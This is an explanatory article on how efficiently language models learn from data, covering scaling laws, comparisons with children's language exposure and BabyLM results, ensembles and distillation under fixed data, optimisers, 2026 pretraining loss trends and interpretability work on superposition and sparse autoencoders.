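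With the refitted constants, the data term is 0.197 at 100 billion tokens. It halves at 665 billion tokens and halves again at 4.4 trillion. But the data term is only a small part of a large model's loss. Hoffmann and colleagues went on to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. The formula gives a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla, of which the data term contributes 0.075. Raising the data to 9.3 trillion tokens would halve that term and cut the total loss by about 2%.

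These constants describe one set of models from 2022, and the factor of 6.7 is not a fixed property of neural networks. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that, for models trained on Wikipedia, the fitted value of A was 4.26 million with one selection of training runs and 239 with another. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a rival formula. When both formulas were fitted to a restricted set of runs, the Chinchilla formula's error on the most distant predictions was about six times the rival's, but the two errors were nearly equal with the full set. The Chinchilla method is still widely used, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026).

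### Why a flattening curve does not prove inefficiency

A learner with a perfect memory could produce the same kind of curve. Suppose 8% of the words in a language depend on facts that each come up about once in a million words. Another 4% depend on facts that come up once in ten million words, 2% on facts that come up once in a hundred million, and so on. The learner remembers every fact after seeing it once. At first it gets 16% of the words wrong. After a few million words it has seen most of the first group of facts, and its error is about 8%. Reducing the error to 4% takes tens of millions of words, because the learner cannot learn facts it has not seen.

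This learner needs ten times as much text for each halving, a worse factor than the refitted Chinchilla one, yet no learner could do better from the same text. The slope is determined by how often the facts appear. To show that a network wastes data, researchers need a second learner that reaches the same performance with less, and for language the obvious candidate is a child.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

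Children hear 2 million to 7 million words a year, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. That is 24 million to 84 million words by age 12, which they round up to 100 million. The estimate includes speech that children overhear. The amount of speech addressed to them varies tenfold or more between cultures and social groups.

Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, compares this with Pythia, a family of open models trained on 300 billion tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 230 billion words, or 2,300 times the child's 100 million. The plausible range for the child is 50 million to 200 million words, which gives a ratio between about 1,150 and 4,600. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives a much larger figure for the newer Llama 3, about 15 trillion tokens, or about 115,000 times the child's 100 million words at the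 same conversion rate. Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025), in *BabyBabelLM*, put current training sets above 10 trillion words.

These ratios are based on how much text developers chose to use, which may be far more than a given skill requires. A model trained on trillions of words also learns chemistry, programming and dozens of languages, which no child does by 13. A fairer test is to train a model on only as many words as a child encounters by that age and measure what it learns.

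### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is a yearly contest, first held in 2023, to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a smaller category. The organisers supply a collection that includes conversations with children, children's books, film subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles, but entrants may use other text instead. At first, entrants could train their models on the text any number of times. Models improved with more passes, so in 2025 the organisers capped training at about ten passes. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) explain that children are unlikely to hear the same text dozens or hundreds of times, and that allowing so many repetitions favours teams with more computing power.

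The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model scores a point when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, collected these results:

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
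| ELC-BERT, a 2023 winner | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Winners in 2025 (a different model for each limit) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2, a standard design | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| MiniBERTa, trained on Wikipedia | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Elsewhere, Bazin and colleagues also give a score of 0.81 for GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words. Individual people score about 0.9 on BLiMP, and the pooled judgement of 20 people scores 0.96. Bazin and colleagues consider it fair to compare models with adults because children process sentences much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. The best model scores a few points below an individual adult after several passes through a text with twice as many words as a five-year-old has heard.

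Networks can learn grammar from far less text than Pythia was trained on. Saldaña Ulloa reports BLiMP scores of 0.744 for a Pythia model with 160 million weights and 0.824 for one with 1.4 billion, both after 300 billion tokens. GPT-BERT scored 0.86 with less than a thousandth of the text. The two studies may have used different test procedures, and GPT-BERT was trained partly to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, which seems to suit the test. Even so, learning common English grammar cannot account for most of the gap between 100 million words and hundreds of billions.

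Results differ for rarer constructions. PoSH-Bench tests constructions that linguists consider hard to learn from what children hear, such as when "want to" can shrink to "wanna". A GPT-2 model scored 0.65 on it after training on 10 million words and only 0.69 with 50 million. Another test involved turning statements such as "Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike" into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's "does" to the front, while a simple rule based on word order would move "doesn't", the first auxiliary. A transformer trained on 9.6 million words of transcribed conversations with children followed the correct rule in only 26% of cases.

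The 2026 contest tested physical knowledge and object tracking as well as grammar. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten leading models in the 10-million-word category as of 8 September. They scored between 67% and 73% on grammar and between 36% and 41% on everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would give 37.5%. On a test of where objects are after a series of moves, they scored between 17% and 29%. The model with the highest overall score got 42.25. This score averages nine measures, including how well a model predicts human reading times, so it is not the share of language the model has mastered. Qiushi Engine, an AI system that plans and runs its own experiments, produced that model.

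### What the small models say about infants

Some researchers have argued that language models refute Noam Chomsky's case for inborn grammar. His argument, known as the poverty of the stimulus, is that the sentences a child hears fit countless possible grammars, yet children settle on the right one, so something inborn must narrow the choice. A transformer has no built-in rules of grammar, so if it learned grammar as well as a child from the same input, that would show such rules are unnecessary.

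Bazin and colleagues conclude in their September 2026 retrospective that the BabyLM results neither refute Chomsky nor prove him right. The models fall short of people, especially on the constructions at the centre of the dispute, but a better learner without built-in grammar might still succeed.

The retrospective also questions whether the training text resembles a child's experience. In 2024, only about 19% of the winning model's training text was transcribed speech, and a 2025 winner used no speech addressed to children. Most models also trained on the same text three to ten times, whereas a child hears a conversation once. The organisers of the early contests replied that people can relearn from memories, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence that remembering is equivalent to another pass through the text.

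Training on conversations instead of encyclopedia articles seems to make little difference to these models. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either scored 0.61 on BLiMP. Bazin and colleagues infer that the models and infants learn differently. This is plausible but uncertain, because linguists still disagree about how much children depend on speech addressed to them, and children in some societies hear very little of it.

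### Generalising from one number

The number game is a more controlled comparison, because people and models see the same examples. A player sees up to four numbers from a hidden group and judges whether each number from 1 to 100 also belongs to it. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave each of 255 sets of examples ten times to o1-mini, an OpenAI model since replaced. They compared its answers with existing human answers, from at least nine people for each judgement.

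They compared both with a Bayesian model, which gives every possible group h a probability after seeing the examples X:

P(h | X) = P(X | h) × P(h) ÷ the sum of P(X | h) × P(h) over all groups

P(h) is how plausible the group was beforehand, and P(X | h) is the chance of drawing those examples from it. This chance is higher for smaller groups, provided they contain the examples. If the examples are 2 and 8, the chance of drawing them from the 50 even numbers up to 100 is 1/50 × 1/50, or 1 in 2,500. There are only six powers of two from 2 to 64, so the chance of drawing them from that group is 1 in 36. The two examples are therefore about 69 times more likely under powers of two than under even numbers, while 8 alone would be about 8 times more likely. The model then averages the predictions of all the groups, weighted by their probability.

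When given only the number 10 or 15, people accepted some nearby numbers and some multiples of five, as the Bayesian model did. o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it had been given. Bazigaran and Sohn compared whole patterns of answers using a measure that runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for completely different ones. People differed from the Bayesian model by 0.36 on average, and o1-mini differed from it by 0.56. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama 3 model generalised more weakly than o1-mini.

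A version of the Bayesian model that ignores prior plausibility fitted o1-mini best, with a difference of 0.42. This explains the single-example result. Given the example 10, a player who considers only how probable each group makes that example will choose the group containing only 10, which makes it certain. o1-mini's answers therefore suggest a different starting assumption rather than an inability to learn rules, and no answer to a one-number puzzle is strictly wrong. The study is good evidence that these models and people generalise differently from one example, but Bazigaran and Sohn call for tests of more recent models.

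### Facts and games

Storing a fact in a network's weights usually takes many exposures. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained small language models on invented biographies so they could count how often each fact appeared. The models stored about two bits of knowledge per weight after 1,000 exposures per fact, and about one bit after 100. These figures measure how much a nearly full network can hold, not the minimum exposures needed for any single fact, and a large network with room to spare may need fewer. A person can often remember a name or a birthplace after hearing it a few times, but the comparison is limited because people aren't expected to memorise a hundred thousand biographies.

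Early game-playing networks also needed far more practice than people. For *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues gave a network about 38 days of playing time on each of 49 Atari games, roughly 450 times the two hours or so that a professional tester practised. The network reached at least 75% of the tester's score on 29 games. In 2021, Ye, Liu and colleagues reported in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that a newer design slightly exceeded the human score on the median game after two hours of play, so the factor of 450 applies to the 2015 method and not to neural networks in general. In both comparisons, the tester had the advantage of already knowing what a ball, a ladder and an enemy were.

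### What the word counts leave out

Counting words understates a child's experience, because a child who hears "cup" may also be looking at one, reaching for it or answering a question about it. A ratio of 2,300 or 115,000 therefore compares amounts of language rather than amounts of information.

Attempts to give small models some of this experience have not yet closed the gap. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry trained on pictures as well as text had beaten the organisers' own models, and that no entry that learned by interacting with another model had beaten the best text-only entries. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), the best grammar score among models trained on dialogue was 56.36%, compared with 72.16% for the standard model, although one of the dialogue models was better at tracking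 objects. These results show that current methods make poor use of pictures and conversation at this scale, but they provide little evidence about how much children gain from either.

A child also starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while a network normally starts with random weights. The network may therefore have to learn from text some of what a child inherits, whether that is grammar, as Chomsky argues, or more general abilities such as attention and memory. People invented writing only about 5,000 years ago, too recently for the brain to have evolved specifically for it. But learning to read reuses parts of the brain that evolved for vision and language, as Saldaña Ulloa notes, so children don't learn to read from scratch.

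Even given this objection, a child needs far less new language than a newly created network to reach the same all-round command of it. But the difference cannot show that the brain has a better learning rule, because the child's result depends on both inheritance and learning. It also does not show that the brain uses less computation. Choshen and colleagues did not limit computation in the contest, partly because some estimates suggest that the entries use no more than a child's brain does.

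Once trained, a large model can learn some tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes tests with sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", in which the verb "holds" must agree with "man". Earlier language models had done worse than chance on such sentences, but the experimenters had given instructions to the human participants and not to the models. When Andrew Lampinen put two example sentences in the prompt, a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion weights did at least as well as people, and the version with 70 billion did better on almost every type of sentence. A model can therefore do poorly without examples because the test is unfair rather than because it learns slowly.

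Models need a great deal of training data before they can learn from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on the BabyLM budget could not do so reliably, and they cite evidence that the necessary circuits appear only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens, roughly 19 to 38 times the words a child hears by age 13. It is therefore fair to compare learning from a prompt to an adult learning a new task, since both rely on extensive earlier training, but not to an infant learning a first language.

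## Trials of ways to learn more from the same data

The best BabyLM entries outscored standard designs trained on the same amount of text, so the training method affects how much a network learns from a given amount of text. Other researchers have fixed the amount of text and set no limit on computation. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks has worked best, matching ordinary training on roughly four to thirteen times as much text. But the networks trained from scratch in these trials were trained on at most 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the amount used for Llama 3.

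### Why more passes and larger networks stop helping

The computation spent on pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by about 3% a year. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) therefore asked how best to train a language model when text is scarce and computation is unlimited. They trained every model on the same 200 million tokens of web text and measured its loss on other text from the same source.

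The usual ways to use extra computation are to train on the same text again or to train a larger network. As a network with 300 million weights made more passes over the text, its loss fell and then rose. Making the network ten times as large lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even though the team had tuned the number of passes for each size.

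The likely cause is overfitting, since extra passes and extra weights both make it easier to memorise the text. The standard protection is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

new weight = old weight − step size × (gradient term + decay × old weight)

With a step size of 0.001 and the usual weight decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.01% of a weight. If the gradient stopped changing that weight, it would take about 6,900 steps to halve. With a decay of 3.2, it would take about 220. Training keeps reinforcing the weights that encode a pattern found throughout the text, but it reinforces the details of a single passage only once per pass, and they fade in between. Kim and colleagues found that the best decay was 0.8 for a network with 150 million weights. For their two largest networks it was 3.2, more than 30 times the usual value.

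With the decay tuned, larger networks always did better, and the loss closely followed

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of weights in billions. The exponent is close to 1, so doubling the network roughly halves its distance from 3.43, the loss the formula predicts for an infinitely large network. At 1.4 billion weights the formula already gives 3.47, which leaves little to gain from size. The limit is an extrapolation from four sizes of network, though it moved by at most 0.02 when the team repeated the runs with different random seeds.

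### Why averaging separately trained networks helps

Kim and colleagues got below 3.43 with an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions they averaged. Each network had 300 million weights and was trained on the same 200 million tokens. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training text, and varying either one alone gave most of the benefit.

For each possible next token, the ensemble takes the geometric mean of its members' probabilities, then rescales these means to add up to 1. Suppose the next word is "milk" and two networks each give it 50%. One network gives "tea" 40% and "sand" 10%, and the other gives "tea" 10% and "sand" 40%. The geometric means are 50% for "milk" and 20% for each of the other words, which add up to 90%. Dividing by 0.9 raises "milk" to 55.6%, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.59. This happens because the networks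 give different probabilities to the wrong words, so the geometric mean reduces those words' combined share while leaving "milk" at 50% before rescaling.

The same arithmetic applies to any prediction:

ensemble's loss = average loss of the members + ln(S)

Here S is the sum of the geometric means before rescaling, 0.9 in the example. It is 1 if all the networks give identical probabilities and less than 1 otherwise, so ln(S) is never positive. An ensemble therefore can't do worse than its average member, and it gains more when the members disagree more.

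To explain why networks trained on the same text make different predictions, Kim and colleagues point to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li about data in which any one of several features is enough to classify most examples. A single network tends to learn one of these features and miss the rest, and networks with different random starts learn different ones. One might recognise a cow by its outline and another by its horns, and the ensemble would use both. The theory is about classification, so it is a plausible but not established explanation for language models.

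The predicted loss of an ensemble of 300-million-weight networks approaches 3.34 as more networks are added, if each uses the settings that work best for a single network. Training each member for more passes with less weight decay lowers this limit to 3.27, even though each member overfits more and does worse alone. This fits the formula above if overfitted networks disagree more, because the gain from disagreement can then exceed the rise in the members' average loss.

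The first loss in the table was measured, and the others are predicted limits. The last column shows how many times as much text ordinary training would need to reach the same loss, where Kim and colleagues report that figure.

| Method | Loss | Text needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, best size and number of passes | 3.75 | 1 |
| One ever-larger network, strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
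| Ever more networks of 300 million weights | 3.34 | – |
| The same, with settings retuned for the group | 3.27 | – |
| Ever more networks, each ever larger | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The 5.17-fold saving is therefore for an ensemble that nobody could build. The best ensemble the team built, five networks of 1.4 billion weights, needed 3.75 times less text than ordinary training, and the best single network needed 2.09 times less. The limits are still a reasonable guide, because an ensemble of only three 300-million-weight networks passed the 3.43 predicted for one infinitely large network.

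Kim and colleagues repeated the work with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the predicted saving stayed above fivefold. Curves fitted to these results suggest the saving would persist with much more text. However, each curve is fitted to four points, most of which are extrapolations, and the team expects the fits to be noisy.

### Putting the gain into one small network

Running an ensemble of eight networks takes eight times as much computation as running one. Distillation, in which a new network learns from the output of a trained one, can remove most of that computation. Kim and colleagues had an eight-member ensemble generate text without a prompt, mixed this text with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a 300-million-weight network from scratch on the mixture.

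The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, compared with 3.57 for the best single network of that size. The new network reached 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth as many weights. Its loss was also below 3.43, the limit that a single network trained directly on the text approaches as it gets larger.

More surprisingly, the method also worked when the teacher was a single network of the same size as the student. The student reached a loss of about 3.43, well below its teacher's, although all the information in the teacher's text had to come from the original tokens or the teacher's random start. Training on a model's own output can make models worse, and Kim and colleagues credit the real text in the mixture with preventing this. According to Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, the student improves because it starts from different random weights and so learns some features of its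 own as well as the teacher's, which makes it much like an ensemble of two networks.

Models with lower loss also did better on other tests. The best ensemble beat the best network trained without strong weight decay by an average of 9% on three sets of questions about science and everyday physical knowledge. The team chose its methods by loss and looked at these questions only at the end, so it could not have tuned the methods to them.

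Kim and colleagues also tried to improve the mathematical ability of an already trained model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, by training it further on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection. The table gives the average score on three mathematics tests.

| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated passes | 35.8% |
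| The same, ensemble of eight | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2% |

The claimed 17.5-fold data saving is generous. Half of the improvement over the original settings came from smaller batches and repeated passes, but the comparison model, trained on 73 billion tokens, did not use the smaller batches. The trial also started with a model already trained on an enormous amount of text, so the result applies to adding a skill to a trained network.

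### The Slowrun contest

Q Labs set up an open contest on the same question, called NanoGPT Slowrun. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text for as long as they like, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. The name is a play on "speedruns", in which entrants have unlimited text and try to reach a set loss in the least time.

In March 2026, qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold saving in data after a few weeks of the contest. An ensemble of ten networks with 1.8 billion weights each, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on a billion. The Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per weight recommends only 5 million weights for this much text, so each network was about 360 times the recommended size. The rule minimises computation, which the contest does not count.

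A later method raised the saving under the Slowrun rules to about 12.9-fold. It builds an ensemble from a few long runs rather than training every member from scratch. Within each run, it repeatedly raises and lowers the step size, changes the weight decay in the opposite direction, and collects a different network from each cycle. Each network also learns from the one before it, and a small held-out set of text is used to set how much each contributes to the final prediction. With about 56 passes over the text, the method matched a strong ensemble that had used 256. That part of the gain saves computation, since both ensembles had the same text.

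The tenfold and 5.17-fold figures aren't directly comparable, because the two trials used different text and different versions of "ordinary training". A weak baseline makes any saving look larger. Contest entrants also try many ideas against the same held-out text, which tends to favour settings that happen to suit it, though this is unlikely to produce a tenfold saving. Two separate groups found that ensembles help a great deal, and their agreement is better evidence than either number.

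### What a different optimiser changes

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, treats each weight separately. It keeps a running average of the weight's gradient and divides it by the gradient's typical size, so weights with large and small gradients change by similar amounts.

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats all the weights between two layers as one matrix. Any matrix M can be written as

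M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V describe a set of independent directions and Σ lists how strong the matrix is in each. Muon applies this to the running average of the gradients, sets every strength to 1, and uses UVᵀ as the update. In practice it approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, which is much cheaper than calculating it exactly.

Two units with two inputs each are enough to show the difference. Suppose the gradient keeps the same values at every step:

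| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 2.55 | 2.45 |
| Unit 2 | 2.45 | 2.55 |

AdamW would change all four weights by the same amount, and both units would learn to respond to both inputs. But the matrix combines a direction of strength 5, which changes all four weights together, with a direction of strength 0.1, which links unit 1 with input 1 and unit 2 with input 2. Muon would set both strengths to 1, giving an update of 1 for those two links and 0 for the other two, so the units would learn to respond to different inputs. Patterns rare in the text often produce only a weak gradient, so Muon may help the network learn them sooner.

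An optimiser that learns faster doesn't always learn more from the same text. In ordinary language-model training, every step uses new text, so an optimiser that reaches a given loss in a quarter fewer steps, with the same amount of text per step, also uses a quarter less text. When the text is fixed, a slower optimiser can make more passes over it and may catch up. A fair test of data efficiency would train each optimiser on the same text for as many passes as it can use, with step size and weight decay tuned separately for each, and compare the lowest loss each reaches on new text. Speedruns can't measure this because they compare how quickly optimisers reach a set loss.

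### Better text compared with better networks

An experiment in September 2026 compared how much the field had gained from better training text and from better networks. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose a public text collection and a publicly documented way to build and train a model. They then trained small models on combinations of the two and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions, most of them multiple-choice.

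Better training text cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better networks, including better optimisers, cut it by a factor of 3.7. The comparison started with GPT-2's design, trained on text from pages that Reddit users had recommended, and ended with the OLMo 2 design, trained on web text that a trained classifier had filtered for quality.

Changing both factors at once gave a gain of about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the six years, rather than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two separate gains. The experiment was tiny by current standards, with at most 10¹⁹ calculations per model, and this probably made better text look more important relative to better network design. Poor text wastes the limited capacity of a small network, whereas a large one may learn something from nearly any text. Many improvements to network design exist to keep very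 large training runs from breaking down, and a small trial does not measure that benefit.

These gains in compute efficiency come from changing the text, so they don't show that networks now learn more from the same text. Filtering even uses up text faster, because it discards most of a collection. The result is also a reason for caution when comparing published models. If two models were trained on different text, the newer one may need less computation mainly because its text was better chosen.

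### The drop in OpenAI's loss in 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a record, going back to GPT-3.5, of how well its models predict text after pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes a model at this stage as a compressor of a very large body of data and argues that developers should use its loss to compare models and set shared safety standards.

The chart shows log-perplexity, another name for the loss. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) defines it as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce major results in mathematics. These losses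 correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

The evaluation group METR analysed the record two days later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since widened the estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

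A scaling law predicts that progress will slow when developers multiply weights and text by the same factor every year. Progress sped up instead, so something must have changed, but the factor of seven depends as much on the slow years as on the fast one. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that steady improvement began with GPT-5.3.

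gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and then use computing power that it had not been able to exploit before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition, which matches the date of the bend. gw does not claim that this is certainly right, only that other explanations have to beat it.

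Anthropic's record gives this account some support. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. If a discovery had sped up the whole field, both curves should bend sharply. However, the two companies used different test text, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

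The measurement may exaggerate the bend. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. If the new method produces fewer, longer tokens, each is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is equally good. That would hide some progress before 2026, but it could not produce the drop during 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI's admission that the test sample is small.

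The public figures don't separate the contributions of data, computation and method. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training computation, which OpenAI did not provide. He also mentions that developers still adjust the share of code in the training text. A larger share would probably lower the loss on OpenAI's code without improving the model's ability to learn, much as language models score higher on benchmarks whose vocabulary matches their training text.

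The loss also does not reflect much of what makes a current model useful. Two indices that combine many capability tests show no matching bend in 2026. According to Techkoll, METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, and that improving at this can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes. Kaplan points out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

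### Whether any of this holds for the largest models

None of these results shows a gain in data efficiency at the scale of the leading models. The closest result concerns computation. Magic, a company that builds coding models, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro on held-out text with about 50 times less computation. With ten times more computation, its model predicted held-out text better than every open model in the comparison.

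Magic estimates computation as 6 × weights × tokens, counting only the weights active for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 49 billion active weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Magic reports an estimate of 1.58 × 10²³ for its own model, but not the number of weights or tokens. If its model also had 49 billion active weights, it would have used about 0.54 trillion tokens, 61 times fewer than DeepSeek's. If it had 1 billion, it would have used about 26 trillion. The saving in computation could therefore mean that Magic's model used far less text than DeepSeek's or nearly as much.

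Magic reports that many changes that improved tiny models did nothing for large ones, which is another reason for caution about the small trials. The company's gain came from tens of changes to the network, optimiser, training objective and text. It therefore tested each one on three models whose computation spanned a factor of 100. Ensembles and heavy weight decay have passed a test of this kind only up to 1.6 billion tokens, and a developer with trillions of tokens is less likely to overfit them.

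## Case studies of the computations inside trained networks

A falling loss means that a network is predicting better, but doesn't explain how it reaches its predictions. To find out, researchers look for parts of a trained network that respond to one recognisable thing, then trace how those parts combine to produce an answer. In large language models, they have traced some answers through several steps and confirmed them by changing the network's internal activity. But each account explains only one behaviour on one input, and the developers of the best-known tracing method got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the inputs they tried.

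### Neurons with several meanings

A few neurons are easy to label, such as the curve detectors in the early layers of image networks, but many others respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in the small language model studied in the paper responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. When such a neuron is active, an observer cannot tell which of these things it is responding to.

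Neurons like these, which researchers call polysemantic, seem to be the norm in language models. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, and the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%. Some of the failures may be due to GPT-4's limitations, but a better explainer would still struggle to describe four unrelated subjects in one phrase.

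### Three features in two neurons

Superposition, which Gorton and Lewis linked to adversarial examples, offers an explanation: features that outnumber the neurons have to share them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with tiny networks that squeeze a list of features into fewer neurons and then try to recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

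Here x is the strength of each feature, h is the activity of each neuron, and x′ is the recovered strength of each feature. Each column of W is one feature's direction, which sets how much that feature adds to each neuron. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of constants, all zero in the following example.

Suppose a network stores three features in two neurons, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

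| Feature | Effect on neuron 1 | Effect on neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Writing | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Both neurons are polysemantic, since neuron 1 reacts to all three features and neuron 2 to two of them. To recover a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's activity by that neuron's number in the feature's row and adds the results. A picture with only fur gives activities of 1 and 0. The recovered values are 1 for fur and −0.5 for each of the others. ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so the network recovers all three features exactly.

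A picture with both fur and wheels gives the two neurons activities of 0.5 and 0.87. From these, the network recovers fur and wheels at 0.5 each, half their true strength. If all three features are present, their effects cancel, both neurons stay at zero and the network recovers nothing. Such errors are called interference.

Interference matters little when features are rare, because they seldom appear together. If each of three features appears independently in 1% of pictures, only about 1% of the pictures with any feature have more than one. If each appears in half of all pictures, that share rises to 57%.

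Elhage and colleagues found that training produces the same pattern. They trained a network to represent five features of differing importance with two neurons. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so larger layers have room for far more features. However, Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

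### An attempt to train readable neurons

One response is to train networks so that each neuron has a single meaning. In 2022, Anthropic reported that replacing the activation function increased the share of neurons that people could label. Bricken and colleagues later removed superposition by allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but many neurons still had several meanings.

They use a single neuron that is either on or off to explain why training favours neurons with more than one meaning. Four situations, A to D, are equally common, and each has a different correct next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network predicts A's token with certainty but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, but its average loss is lower,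 at ln 2, or 0.69.

In this example, the loss is 0.13 higher when the neuron is readable. Bricken and colleagues had expected readable networks to perform much worse, which they would have accepted for research, but they concluded that design changes could not make a language model fully readable. Their argument is about limiting how many neurons are active and has little bearing on other designs, such as networks with very few connections.

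### How a sparse autoencoder separates the features

The alternative is to leave the network as it is and untangle its activity afterwards. Bricken and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of second network that Gorton and Lewis later used to count active features in ResNet-18:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − c) + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Now x is the activity of the network under study and fᵢ is the strength of feature i. The weights eᵢ detect the feature, which adds activity along the direction dᵢ, and c and bᵢ are constants. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction x̂, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them.

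The researchers ran a language model with one layer of 512 neurons on text and recorded 8 billion sets of activations. For each set, the autoencoder calculated the feature strengths and rebuilt the activations from them. Training then adjusted the autoencoder's weights to lower the loss, while the language model stayed unchanged. Some features stopped responding to anything, so the researchers periodically reset them to match activations that the autoencoder was rebuilding badly. They trained versions with 512 to 131,072 features and studied one with 4,096 in detail. Its typical feature was easier for people to interpret than a typical neuron.

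The penalty can also create features that the original network does not have. In the two-neuron example, fur and wheels together produce activities of 0.5 and 0.87. With λ at 0.1, reconstructing these activities from the separate fur and wheels features, each at full strength, gives a penalty of 0.2. A single new "fur with wheels" feature pointing in the direction (0.5, 0.87) would reduce the penalty to 0.1. A feature's label therefore does not prove that the original network represents the labelled concept as a single feature.

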